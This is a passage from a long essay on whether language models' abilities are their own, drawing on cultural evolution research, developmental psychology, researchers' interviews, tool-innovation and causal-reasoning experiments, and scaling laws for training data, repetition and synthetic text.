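The comparison still has some use as a warning. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), suggest treating the table machine as a null hypothesis, a deflationary explanation to accept until evidence rules it out. For example, a model that had seen an exam's questions in training might answer them from memory. Millière and Buckner conclude that models do more than recall, because models can blend patterns from their training data into new outputs. They add that many empiricist philosophers have thought flexibly copying abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence, including creativity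 and rational decisions.

Limited storage doesn't prove that a model is intelligent, because there are unintelligent ways to save space. Block mentions a hybrid that combines a few prepared conversations with tricks like those in a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about the user's father. A model might be an enormous collection of such tricks. To find out, researchers have to examine how it produces its answers, and knowing that it learned from people doesn't help them.

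### How much people inherit

Another problem with the premise that borrowed competence isn't one's own is that people would then have very little competence of their own.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) with stories of stranded explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and lived partly on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely. The explorers didn't follow the local way of preparing it, which reduces a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker although they were eating plenty of it, and both died. They were resourceful, but they lacked a method that generations had developed. Henrich calls a population that shares knowledge in this way a collective brain. Its inventiveness depends on its size and how well its members are connected, as well as on how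 clever each of them is, because most inventions recombine things that already exist.

Henrich's examples mostly concern knowledge and skills. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people also inherit ways of thinking through culture. Reading is the least controversial example. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved a special capacity for reading, but after years of teaching, children can read quickly and almost automatically. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking also develop largely through social learning, from a fairly modest genetic starting point. Many psychologists disagree, especially about language. If Heyes is even partly right, people also borrow some of the abilities they use to reason.

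The cultural intelligence hypothesis offers a different explanation of the same dependence, which is that humans evolved special social skills for learning from others rather than more intelligence of every kind. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested it on 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, as reported in *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007). In one task, the children followed the experimenter's example to get food out of a tube, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Bownds's *Social cognitive skills unique to humans* (2007), the children and the chimpanzees had very similar skills for dealing with the physical world, but the children were well ahead of both ape species in dealing with the social world.

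The experimenters were human, which may have given the children an advantage on the social tasks, but that would not explain why the children did no better than chimpanzees on the physical ones. Adults are much better than chimpanzees at physical problems, so most of that superiority must appear after the age of two. Schooling and other learning from people are a likely source, although brains also continue to mature. The result supports the view that people borrow much of their competence. It also suggests that their talent for borrowing evolved and did not come from anyone's records.

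Shalizi accepts that people depend heavily on tradition, and cites this study. Another co-author of the 2025 paper, the sociologist James Evans, has since made human dependence on others central to his account of intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe human intelligence as collective. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the wider economy.

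All this suggests that competence can be a person's own even if they got it from others. We say that someone who learned French from a teacher can speak French. The same standard should apply to a model. If it can use what it learned on new cases, the ability is its own in the ordinary sense, though credit for the method still belongs to the people who discovered it.

### What people add to what they inherit

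Defenders of the cultural technology thesis can accept most of this, because their main argument is about innovation. Farrell and colleagues write, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." If everyone only imitated, a culture would have nothing to pass on. People had to find the right way to prepare nardoo before anyone could copy it.

Gopnik thinks this kind of discovery begins very early. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado, picks it up and turns it over, and many of his attempts could never get any of it into his mouth. Gopnik sees these as experiments. She argues that children and scientists change their theories largely by acting on the world and seeing what happens, and her laboratory studies of how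 children learn about causes support this.

In Henrich's account, however, a community can arrive at a good recipe without anybody understanding it. People vary the steps, sometimes by accident, and keep the versions that seem to work. This process also needs feedback from the world, because people have to eat the food to learn whether the recipe works. A corpus contains the results of many such trials, and pretraining adds no new ones. A base model can repeat an old mistake about nardoo and has no way to test it.

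This is a real difference between people and base models, but it concerns the ability to extend and correct knowledge. Most drivers have never discovered anything about driving, yet they drive competently. So the defenders' argument is a good reason to deny that a base model is an inquirer, but a much weaker one to deny that its competence is its own.

### What working agents change

The 2025 arguments described models mainly as producers of text, but developers now routinely run them as agents. Typically, the model proposes an action, such as searching a website or running a program. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then proposes the next action. This can continue for hours. Evans and colleagues describe agents that start copies of themselves, give the copies different parts of a task and combine the results. *The marionette theater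 of AI*, by the literary scholar Ted Underwood, describes another kind of agent that keeps a memory between conversations. Underwood writes that these agents make plans and take notes about the people they meet, although they sometimes fail to take the notes.

Agents built on language models contradict some of the claims from 2025. Shalizi wrote that year that language models are not reasoning or planning systems, and that they lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts to reduce the difference. An agent repairing software easily meets that standard, since it runs the tests, reads which ones failed, changes the code and repeats this until they pass. Even if the model itself only samples text and the loop around it does the rest, it is fair to judge the whole system, because a thermostat's sensor has no goal on its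 own either.

The statement that models have no conception of truth and falsity is also too broad. It was meant to explain why they make things up, which they still do. But an agent can predict that a program will print 12, run it, see 15, and look for the error. Within that task, it is revising a belief against evidence that comes from a computer rather than from anything a person wrote. In his 2026 talk, Shalizi still denies that generative AI is "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence", but at least the "problem-solving" part of this denial is no longer tenable.

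The claim about scaling is harder to judge. Farrell and colleagues said that more data and computing power, applied to the designs of the time, would not produce agents. Besides scaling up, developers added a great deal of reinforcement learning, along with tools and external memory, so this narrow claim may be true. But Farrell and colleagues also wrote that all artificial systems were very far from the human capacities in question, and advised readers to set aside the subject of agents. That advice looks worse now. A year later Evans, who co-wrote the paper, wrote about a world in which most "socially intelligent minds" would be non-biological.

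Other parts of the thesis hold up better. An agent's parameters usually don't change while it works, so it retains what it learns for later tasks only if it saves notes or its developer trains it further. Agents set themselves many intermediate goals, but the overall task usually comes from a person. An agent that fixes a program still relies on what thousands of programmers explained to each other online.

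Something that is part of a social technology can also be an agent, as a story Shalizi retells shows. In January 1956, the computer that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon needed for their theorem-proving program had not yet arrived. Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students in a university building and gave each of them a card with the instructions for one component. Together they proved the theorems by following the cards. The children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, were parts of an information-processing system that evening while still being agents with their own plans.

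## The case that evolved capacities are a separate source of competence

A child and a kitten can grow up in the same house and hear the same conversations, but only the child learns to talk. People need something inborn to learn from culture, though researchers disagree about what it is. Some think evolution gave people knowledge, for instance about grammar or solid objects, while others think it mainly gave them good ways of learning. A third view is that evolution did for animals roughly what pretraining does for models. Which view is right affects whether more text could give a model what people are born with.

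### Innate knowledge

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that children are born with the basic principles of grammar, because what they hear is too sparse to teach them. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front. A child who moved the first "is" would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" That rule works for simple sentences like "The dog is hungry", so it would be a natural one to guess, yet children hardly ever make this mistake. Chomsky concludes that they never consider the rule, because they already expect grammar to depend on how phrases nest inside one another.

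The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes a similar case for what she calls core knowledge, a small set of early systems for reasoning about objects, number and agents, among other things. Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at events, since they tend to look longer at surprising ones. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing back towards a box. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped there. Spelke and Fei Xu later found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16, but not from 12. Babies also seem to expect a person who reaches for something to have a goal.

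Language models write grammatically without a built-in grammar, which is awkward for Chomsky's view that grammar is innate. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, take this as a sign that patterns in text may be enough for learning complex syntax. But models read far more than any child hears, so their success doesn't show that children learn grammar in the same way. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, argue that we can learn very little from models about what is innate, because a very different process can produce similar output. That goes a little too far, because the success of models does refute the claim that no learner could get grammar from text alone, though it doesn't show what a child needs.

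### Innate ways of learning

Alison Gopnik puts more weight on how children learn than on what they know at birth. With Yiu and Kosoy, she distinguishes transmission from truth-seeking. Transmission means faithfully passing on what others say or do, whether or not it is correct. Children are so inclined to do this that they often copy steps that have no effect on the result. Truth-seeking means inferring what in the world produced the evidence, and changing one's mind when new evidence comes in. Children do both, but Yiu and colleagues argue that nothing in a language model's training aims at truth-seeking. They add that some reinforcement learning systems come closer to it. This matters more now that developers use so much reinforcement learning on language models.

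Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, takes a more radical position. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he describes learning as trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting to reach a goal. A language model instead learns from examples of what a person did in some situation, which Sutton says animals never get. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he gives the example of a teacher who can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say "Paris". The child has to find that out by trying.

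Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and calls language a small veneer on top. Gopnik, by contrast, considers imitation essential to human culture. Patel raised Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunters, who have to copy their elders because nobody could work out the whole procedure alone. Sutton agreed, but still saw copying as a small addition to trial and error. This is the least convincing part of his position, because squirrels are also very good at trial and error, so the small addition seems to explain much of what people can do and squirrels can't.

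Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". His main complaint is that a language model's parameters stop changing once people start using it.

### Animals and ghosts

In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 conversation with Patel, Karpathy argues against Sutton's hope for a single algorithm that learns everything from scratch, because animals don't start from scratch. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. It has had no time to learn this, so evolution must have built it in. Karpathy suspects that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing.

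Developers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot of knowledge and some intelligence. He calls the result a "ghost" rather than an animal, a purely digital entity that mimics people. He thinks developers can and should make these ghosts more like animals over time.

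Patel objected that pretraining passes on knowledge itself, whereas evolution seems to pass on a method for finding knowledge, since the genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy accepted part of this but replied that pretraining also builds the cognitive core, including circuits for in-context learning, the ability that let Chinchilla adapt to photographs. In his view, then, pretraining resembles evolution because it also produces a learner.

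*Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentioned the idea that training mimics evolution rather than childhood in 2023, and noted that there was no relevant experimental work yet. Training differs from evolution in that a language model copies creatures that evolution had already produced, whereas evolution had nobody to copy. The model could therefore pick up some evolved human tendencies from what people write.

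### New uses for old objects

Yiu and colleagues tested whether models could find new uses for familiar things. In one problem, participants had to choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The teapot is the right choice because one can trace around its base, though people associate compasses with rulers. For comparison, the researchers also asked which object went best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler. They tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five models, and gave the models each problem six times to cover every order of the options.

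| | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, did much worse than chance at the harder task. It presumably tended to pick the associated object, as a system that relied on which words occur together would. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

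These scores are now out of date, and even at the time they supported a weaker conclusion. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that the children trailed the adults by 10.5 points and GPT-4 trailed the children by only 9.3, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. The gap between GPT-4 and the children is also less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

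Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, so that none could have been in the models' training data, and added a second tempting wrong answer to each. The right choices included a wig for sweeping the floor and a swimming cap for carrying water. British adults got 88.2% right. When told to evaluate each object before choosing, GPT-4o got 86.0%, which was not significantly different from the adults' score, and GPT-3.5 got 52.3%. GPT-3.5 wrote that a swimming cap keeps water out but not that it could therefore hold water.

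GPT-4o still usually failed one problem, which was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. It usually chose a peeler because a ruler isn't sharp. But a ruler is thin and hard enough to cut a cucumber, and 80% of the adults in the first of the two experiments chose it. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without handling such objects. GPT-4o also fell further behind the adults when there were nine options instead of four, scoring 71.0% against their 79.1%.

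Choosing from a list is easier than coming up with a plan, so *CreativityBench* (2026) has models write out a solution. Another model then scores the solution from 1 to 5 for how sensibly it uses the available objects. A plan loses marks if it relies on a pulley when there is only a rope, a plank and a brick.

### Finding out how a machine works

The other experiments used a "blicket detector", a box that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The made-up word and unfamiliar machine are meant to stop people relying on what others have taught them. Some machines light up with any one blicket, while others need a combination. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), children aged four to six saw demonstrations on two machines and then experimented freely with a third, which had three new objects.

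According to Yiu and colleagues, even four-year-olds worked out which objects were blickets. The researchers then described the children's tests and results in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA. The models didn't infer the right kind of rule. Some cited the researchers' earlier articles on blickets as the source of their answers, which shows how hard it is to keep a published test new to language models.

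Kosoy and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning agents from scratch for up to 3 million steps. The agents learned the arrangements they practised on but did badly on ones held back from training, so trial and error alone didn't produce what the children could do. The researchers caution that the agents may have had too few arrangements to generalize from, because only a small number were possible. The children had four or more years of other experience, so their success doesn't show which of their abilities were inborn.

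The most useful retest is *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026), which renamed the blickets "nexioms" and used four objects, two of which, A and B, were nexioms. If either nexiom is enough to light the machine, testing each object alone solves the problem in four tests. If the machine needs both, it stays dark in all four tests. Starting with all four objects and then leaving out one at a time works better, because the machine then stays dark only when A or B is missing. This takes five tests, but the learner has to think of the method.

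GPT-5 found both the nexioms and the rule in 22 of 24 trials when the machine needed both objects, compared with 34 of 51 adults. When either object was enough, it was right in all 24 trials, compared with 48 of 51 adults. In the harder version, its successful runs took slightly fewer tests on average than successful adults did (10.4 compared with 11.2). Other models did much worse, and DeepSeek's chat model succeeded once in 24 attempts.

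Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally perform worse than the top humans on the harder rule. But they define the top humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. It is fairer to say that GPT-5 did better than the average adult. But its 24 trials were only six arrangements repeated four times, and the researchers didn't test children.

That last omission matters because young children sometimes beat adults at this task. When people only watch demonstrations, preschoolers readily infer that a machine needs a combination of objects, while adults tend to assume that one object is enough. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that language model agents have the same bias as adults. This is consistent with models having absorbed adult habits from adult writing, though other explanations are possible.

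Samiei and colleagues also found good evidence for Gopnik's emphasis on exploration, at least in people. On the harder rule, 69% of the adults who chose their own tests identified the nexioms, against 45% of those who watched the same tests and results. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% succeeded, perhaps partly because the mismatch confused them. A base model is like the people who watched. GPT-5 had further training and could choose its own tests, so its success doesn't show what a model trained only on text would have achieved.

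### Skills that no ancestor needed

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the company SSI, doubts that a rich evolved prior explains why people learn so well. He said this to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He accepts that evolution has probably given people such a prior for vision, hearing and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. This might explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

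Mathematics and programming, by contrast, are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever reasons that if people still learn them quickly and robustly, an evolved prior for those skills can't be the explanation, and people "might just have better machine learning, period".

Sutskever's argument directly challenges innate knowledge as a general explanation of human competence. It is also a problem for Karpathy's comparison, because pretraining would be a poor substitute for evolution if evolution's main contribution was a learning method that pretraining doesn't reproduce. It is much less of a problem for Gopnik and Sutton, because evolution presumably produced the better learning method too, which makes Sutskever's conclusion close to theirs. He differs from them mainly in expecting that method to rest on a general principle of machine learning, and he takes the existence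 of people as proof that such learning is possible.

Most people need years of teaching to learn mathematics, and many never become good at it, so the premise that people learn it quickly needs some qualification. In the same interview, Patel notes that models are already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding. The argument therefore has to be about how much practice people need and how reliable they are afterwards, rather than how good they become.

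The argument is weaker when it infers that people have no useful prior for a skill because the skill is recent. New skills may reuse old capacities, as reading reuses vision and spoken language. Mathematics could build on the early sense of number that Spelke studies, and programming on the ability to plan and give instructions. People also designed algebraic notation and programming languages for other people to learn, and probably dropped versions that were too confusing. These subjects might suit human minds because earlier generations made them that way.

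Sutskever gives an example that fits this reply, recalling a person he read about who lost all emotion after brain damage. The person still spoke well and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions act like a value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A learner driver, for instance, senses at once that they are driving badly. Sutskever thinks emotions still work in the modern world because they are simple. If so, a capacity that evolved long before cars existed helps people learn to drive.

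Still, reuse explains how people start learning a new skill better than it explains how far they progress. A sense of number too coarse to distinguish 8 dots from 12 falls far short of what algebra requires. And if the same old capacities can support algebra, programming and chess, together they begin to resemble the general learning method that Sutskever has in mind. Researchers could separate the two explanations by teaching people and models something that resembles no ancestral task, such as an arbitrary system of symbols. People's advantage should shrink on such a task if it comes from reuse, but remain if it comes from a better general method.

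### What more text should change

These positions lead to different expectations about larger corpora.

| Position | Expected effect of more text | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Innate knowledge (Chomsky, Spelke) | It can replace missing knowledge that people write about, but a model needs much more of it than a child does | A model with nothing built in learns grammar from as little language as a child hears |
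| Exploration (Gopnik) | Models get better at passing on and recombining what people know, but not at discovery | A model trained only on text matches children on new causal problems |
| Learning from experience (Sutton) | Models improve until human writing runs short, and then systems that learn from experience overtake them | Systems that learn from experience have ample computing power and still fall behind |
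| Pretraining as a substitute for evolution (Karpathy) | Models gain knowledge, but relying on it can hold them back on unfamiliar problems | Removing a model's factual knowledge also ruins its reasoning |
| A better learning method (Sutskever) | Models improve, but even 100 times the scale would not transform everything | Scale alone lets models learn new skills from as few examples as people need |

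The retests bear most directly on Gopnik's expectation. In July 2026 she still held, in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, that children have abilities AI lacks, but models have improved a great deal at the two tasks her group chose to show this. The improvement doesn't prove that text was enough. Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4 outperformed older models because of its training on images or because of human feedback, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many more ways. A cleaner test would be to give new problems of this kind to base models that differ only in how much text they were trained on.

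## What more data buys, and what it does not

To find out what text contributes, researchers train many base models that differ only in their number of parameters or training tokens. In these experiments, more text reliably lowers loss, but each further increase helps less. A model's size and training method also limit how far its loss can fall, so data is one of several causes of capability and matters most when it is the main limit.

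### A formula for loss

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training text would make the name of a novelist's next character fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates that depend on the exponents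 a and b.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 models from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that the paper had also rounded b too much. Their corrected version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

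Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer with ten times as much computation could train a larger model, use more text, or do both.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
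|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the text | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| Ten times the size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| About 3.2 times both | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Training on ten times as much text raises the geometric average probability of the true next token from 13.9% to 14.5%. Another tenfold increase, to 140 trillion tokens, would lower the loss by only 0.018. Even unlimited text wouldn't bring the loss of a model this size below about 1.90. Dividing the computation between model size and text works better than using it all on either one.

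These predictions are rough. The largest experiment behind the formula used 500 billion tokens, so 14 trillion is a long extrapolation. The constants apply only to one corpus and tokenizer, and we can't compare these losses with those of the K2-Horizon models. Small errors in the constants can also change the predictions. With the original constants, ten times the text would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.068 instead of 0.043, about 60% more.

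Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, and the corrected formula puts the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that this guidance holds under various changes to the analysis. Earlier developers had used far less text. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens for each of its 175 billion parameters. Chinchilla tested the new rule by using the same amount of computation as an older model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, over 7 points more than Gopher, which shows that the largest models of that time were limited more by their training text than by their size.

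Developers now train many smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had about 1,875 training tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, this model's limited size adds about 0.173 to its loss, and its limited text adds about 0.032. Doubling its 15 trillion tokens would lower its loss by less than 0.01.

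### Where the exponent comes from

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how quickly returns diminish but did not explain the rate. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives an exponent for text from two properties of the text.

The first property is how quickly the links between words weaken with distance. "Umbrella" makes "rain" more likely a few words later but hardly affects the word fifty places on. If the link between tokens n places apart weakens as n^−β, a model trained on P tokens can learn to use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)), because random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√P. More text extends that distance.

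The second property is how much context helps predict the next token. The avoidable uncertainty that remains after reading n tokens of context shrinks as n^−γ. If a model quickly learns to use everything within the usable distance, substituting that distance for n gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β at 0.88 and γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From these values they predicted an exponent of 0.185, which means ten times the text should remove about 35% of the reducible loss. For Wikipedia articles, they predicted an exponent of 0.141, which means a reduction of about 28%. They then trained small models on each corpus, and the losses were consistent with these predictions. The test is not completely independent, because they had to estimate γ from trained models, but several kinds of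 network gave nearly the same value.

If the theory is right, the text largely determines how fast a model improves with more of it, which favours the view that data drives capability. But the theory probably holds only for certain kinds of network. The researchers expect shallow networks to improve more slowly, and they leave open whether some other design could improve faster. In their tests, the usable distances were only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in 100,000 or more. Both exponents are also well below the 0.366 in the corrected formula, which comes from a different corpus and larger models, and the theory doesn't yet explain that figure.

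### When new text runs out

Each year, web text grows by about 3%, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold, according to estimates in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025). Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text more than once. Each pass is called an epoch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure how well repeating data substitutes for adding new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They also fitted a formula in which seeing U tokens once and then R more times is equivalent to seeing U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)) different tokens once.

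| Epochs | Worth, in fresh corpora of the same length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 |

In this formula, repetition eventually stops helping but never does harm. Real models can get worse with repetition because they overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that don't help with other text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues instead and adds a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with repetition and model size and shrinks with more unique text.

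For 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of computation, the older law recommends a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, while the newer one recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and measured a loss of 2.96 for the first and 2.88 for the second. According to them, the recommendations differ because Muennighoff and colleagues took constants from the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting them to their own.

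*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition by finding how much fresh text would produce the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models with 300 tokens per parameter.

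This is compatible with the finding that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, because returns diminish and a model can lose a good deal of useful text with little effect on its loss. In the Chinchilla example, removing 30% of the text raises the predicted loss by only about 0.01.

Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition. When trained on the same billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters after about four. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs for web text stayed close to four. Repeating each portion of the text many times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with going through the whole corpus repeatedly.

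### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computation. With the usual settings, their models overfitted when they had too many parameters or trained for too many epochs. Weight decay, a standard remedy, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that only patterns the text keeps reinforcing remain. Their larger models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay, and with that setting, loss kept falling as the models grew.

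Kim and colleagues made further gains with ensembles, training several models separately on the same text from different random starting values and combining their predictions. Together, three 300-million-parameter models did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The researchers estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined improvements at their limit. They also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

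This counts against the idea that a corpus fixes what a model can learn, since the text stayed the same and only the method changed. The corpus was tiny by current standards, and the figure of 5.17 relies on extrapolation. But the researchers also used repetition and ensembles to train an existing model further on mathematical text, and got better results with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

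Smaller changes to training can also help. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary text and on copies of it with some tokens hidden at random. They estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, even with strong weight decay already in use.

Another option is to have a model write more text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, did this without help from a stronger model. They found pairs of related documents in their corpus and trained a model to write the second document when given the first. They then had it write billions of tokens of new text. For example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans when given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego. Finally, they trained a fresh model on both the old and new text.

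They compared this with repeating the real text 20 times and with using far more real text, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. The figures below are average scores on six question-answering tests for models with 3 billion parameters.

| Training text | 200 billion tokens in total | 1 trillion tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| A small corpus, 20 times (10 billion and 50 billion unique tokens) | 47.7% | 55.4% |
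| The small corpus plus synthetic text | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| Much more real text (200 billion and 482 billion unique tokens) | 53.2% | 57.1% |

In the two experiments, the synthetic text delivered 42% and 48% of the improvement that came from more real text, even though 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The model that wrote the synthetic documents had learned only from the original corpus, so the method added no outside information. It probably helped by making connections between documents easier to learn. Extra text had a small effect in the larger experiment, where almost ten times as much unique text raised the average score by less than 2 points.

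### Equal amounts of different text

Yang and colleagues took their documents from DCLM, a public collection of filtered web pages. They report that about 80% of its 4 trillion tokens were duplicates. A version without the duplicates had 769 billion tokens.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared older and newer corpora by training the same kind of model on each, which is the cleanest way to compare corpora. However, the newer corpora came from broader collections of web pages and were also better filtered, so the comparison doesn't show how much filtering alone contributed.

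Muennighoff and colleagues tested filtering separately and found that it helped mainly with noisy datasets. They also found that mixing Python code into English text could double the effective number of training tokens, even when they tested models only on ordinary-language tasks. A developer who is short of English text can therefore use some code instead.

Filtering leaves a smaller corpus that has to be repeated more often, and repeated text is less useful than new text. Suppose a developer has enough computation to train on as many tokens as a corpus contains. Keeping only the best tenth means repeating it ten times, which is as useful as training once on 7.8 times as much new text, according to the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. The selected text then has to be only about 30% more useful per token than the full corpus to justify the filtering. With ten times the computation,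 the choice is between ten epochs of the full corpus and 100 epochs of the best tenth, and the selected text has to be almost five times as useful. The best filter therefore depends on how much computation the developer has.

Using higher-quality text also doesn't seem to delay overfitting much when the text is repeated. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, a heavily filtered corpus, and overfitting began after a similar number of epochs. The kind of text matters more. Chai and Xiong trained small models on seven sources separately for up to 16 epochs. The loss on books never rose, but the loss on code ended well above its minimum. They link the difference to how predictable each source is, since models overfit soonest on code, the most predictable source.

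### From loss to capability

Developers care about loss mainly because it indicates what a model can do. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same corpus and tested them at many points during training. Models with equal loss got similar scores on 12 tests, regardless of their size or how much text they had been trained on, so a small model could match a larger one if it was trained on more text.

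This result applies to models that share a corpus and tokenizer. Models trained on different corpora can have equal loss but different strengths, as the comparison of models on code, science and news suggested. Changes to the training method can also weaken the link between loss and task performance. In one of the comparisons by Lovelace and colleagues, a model with slightly higher loss (2.93 against 2.92) did better on a set of 19 language tasks.

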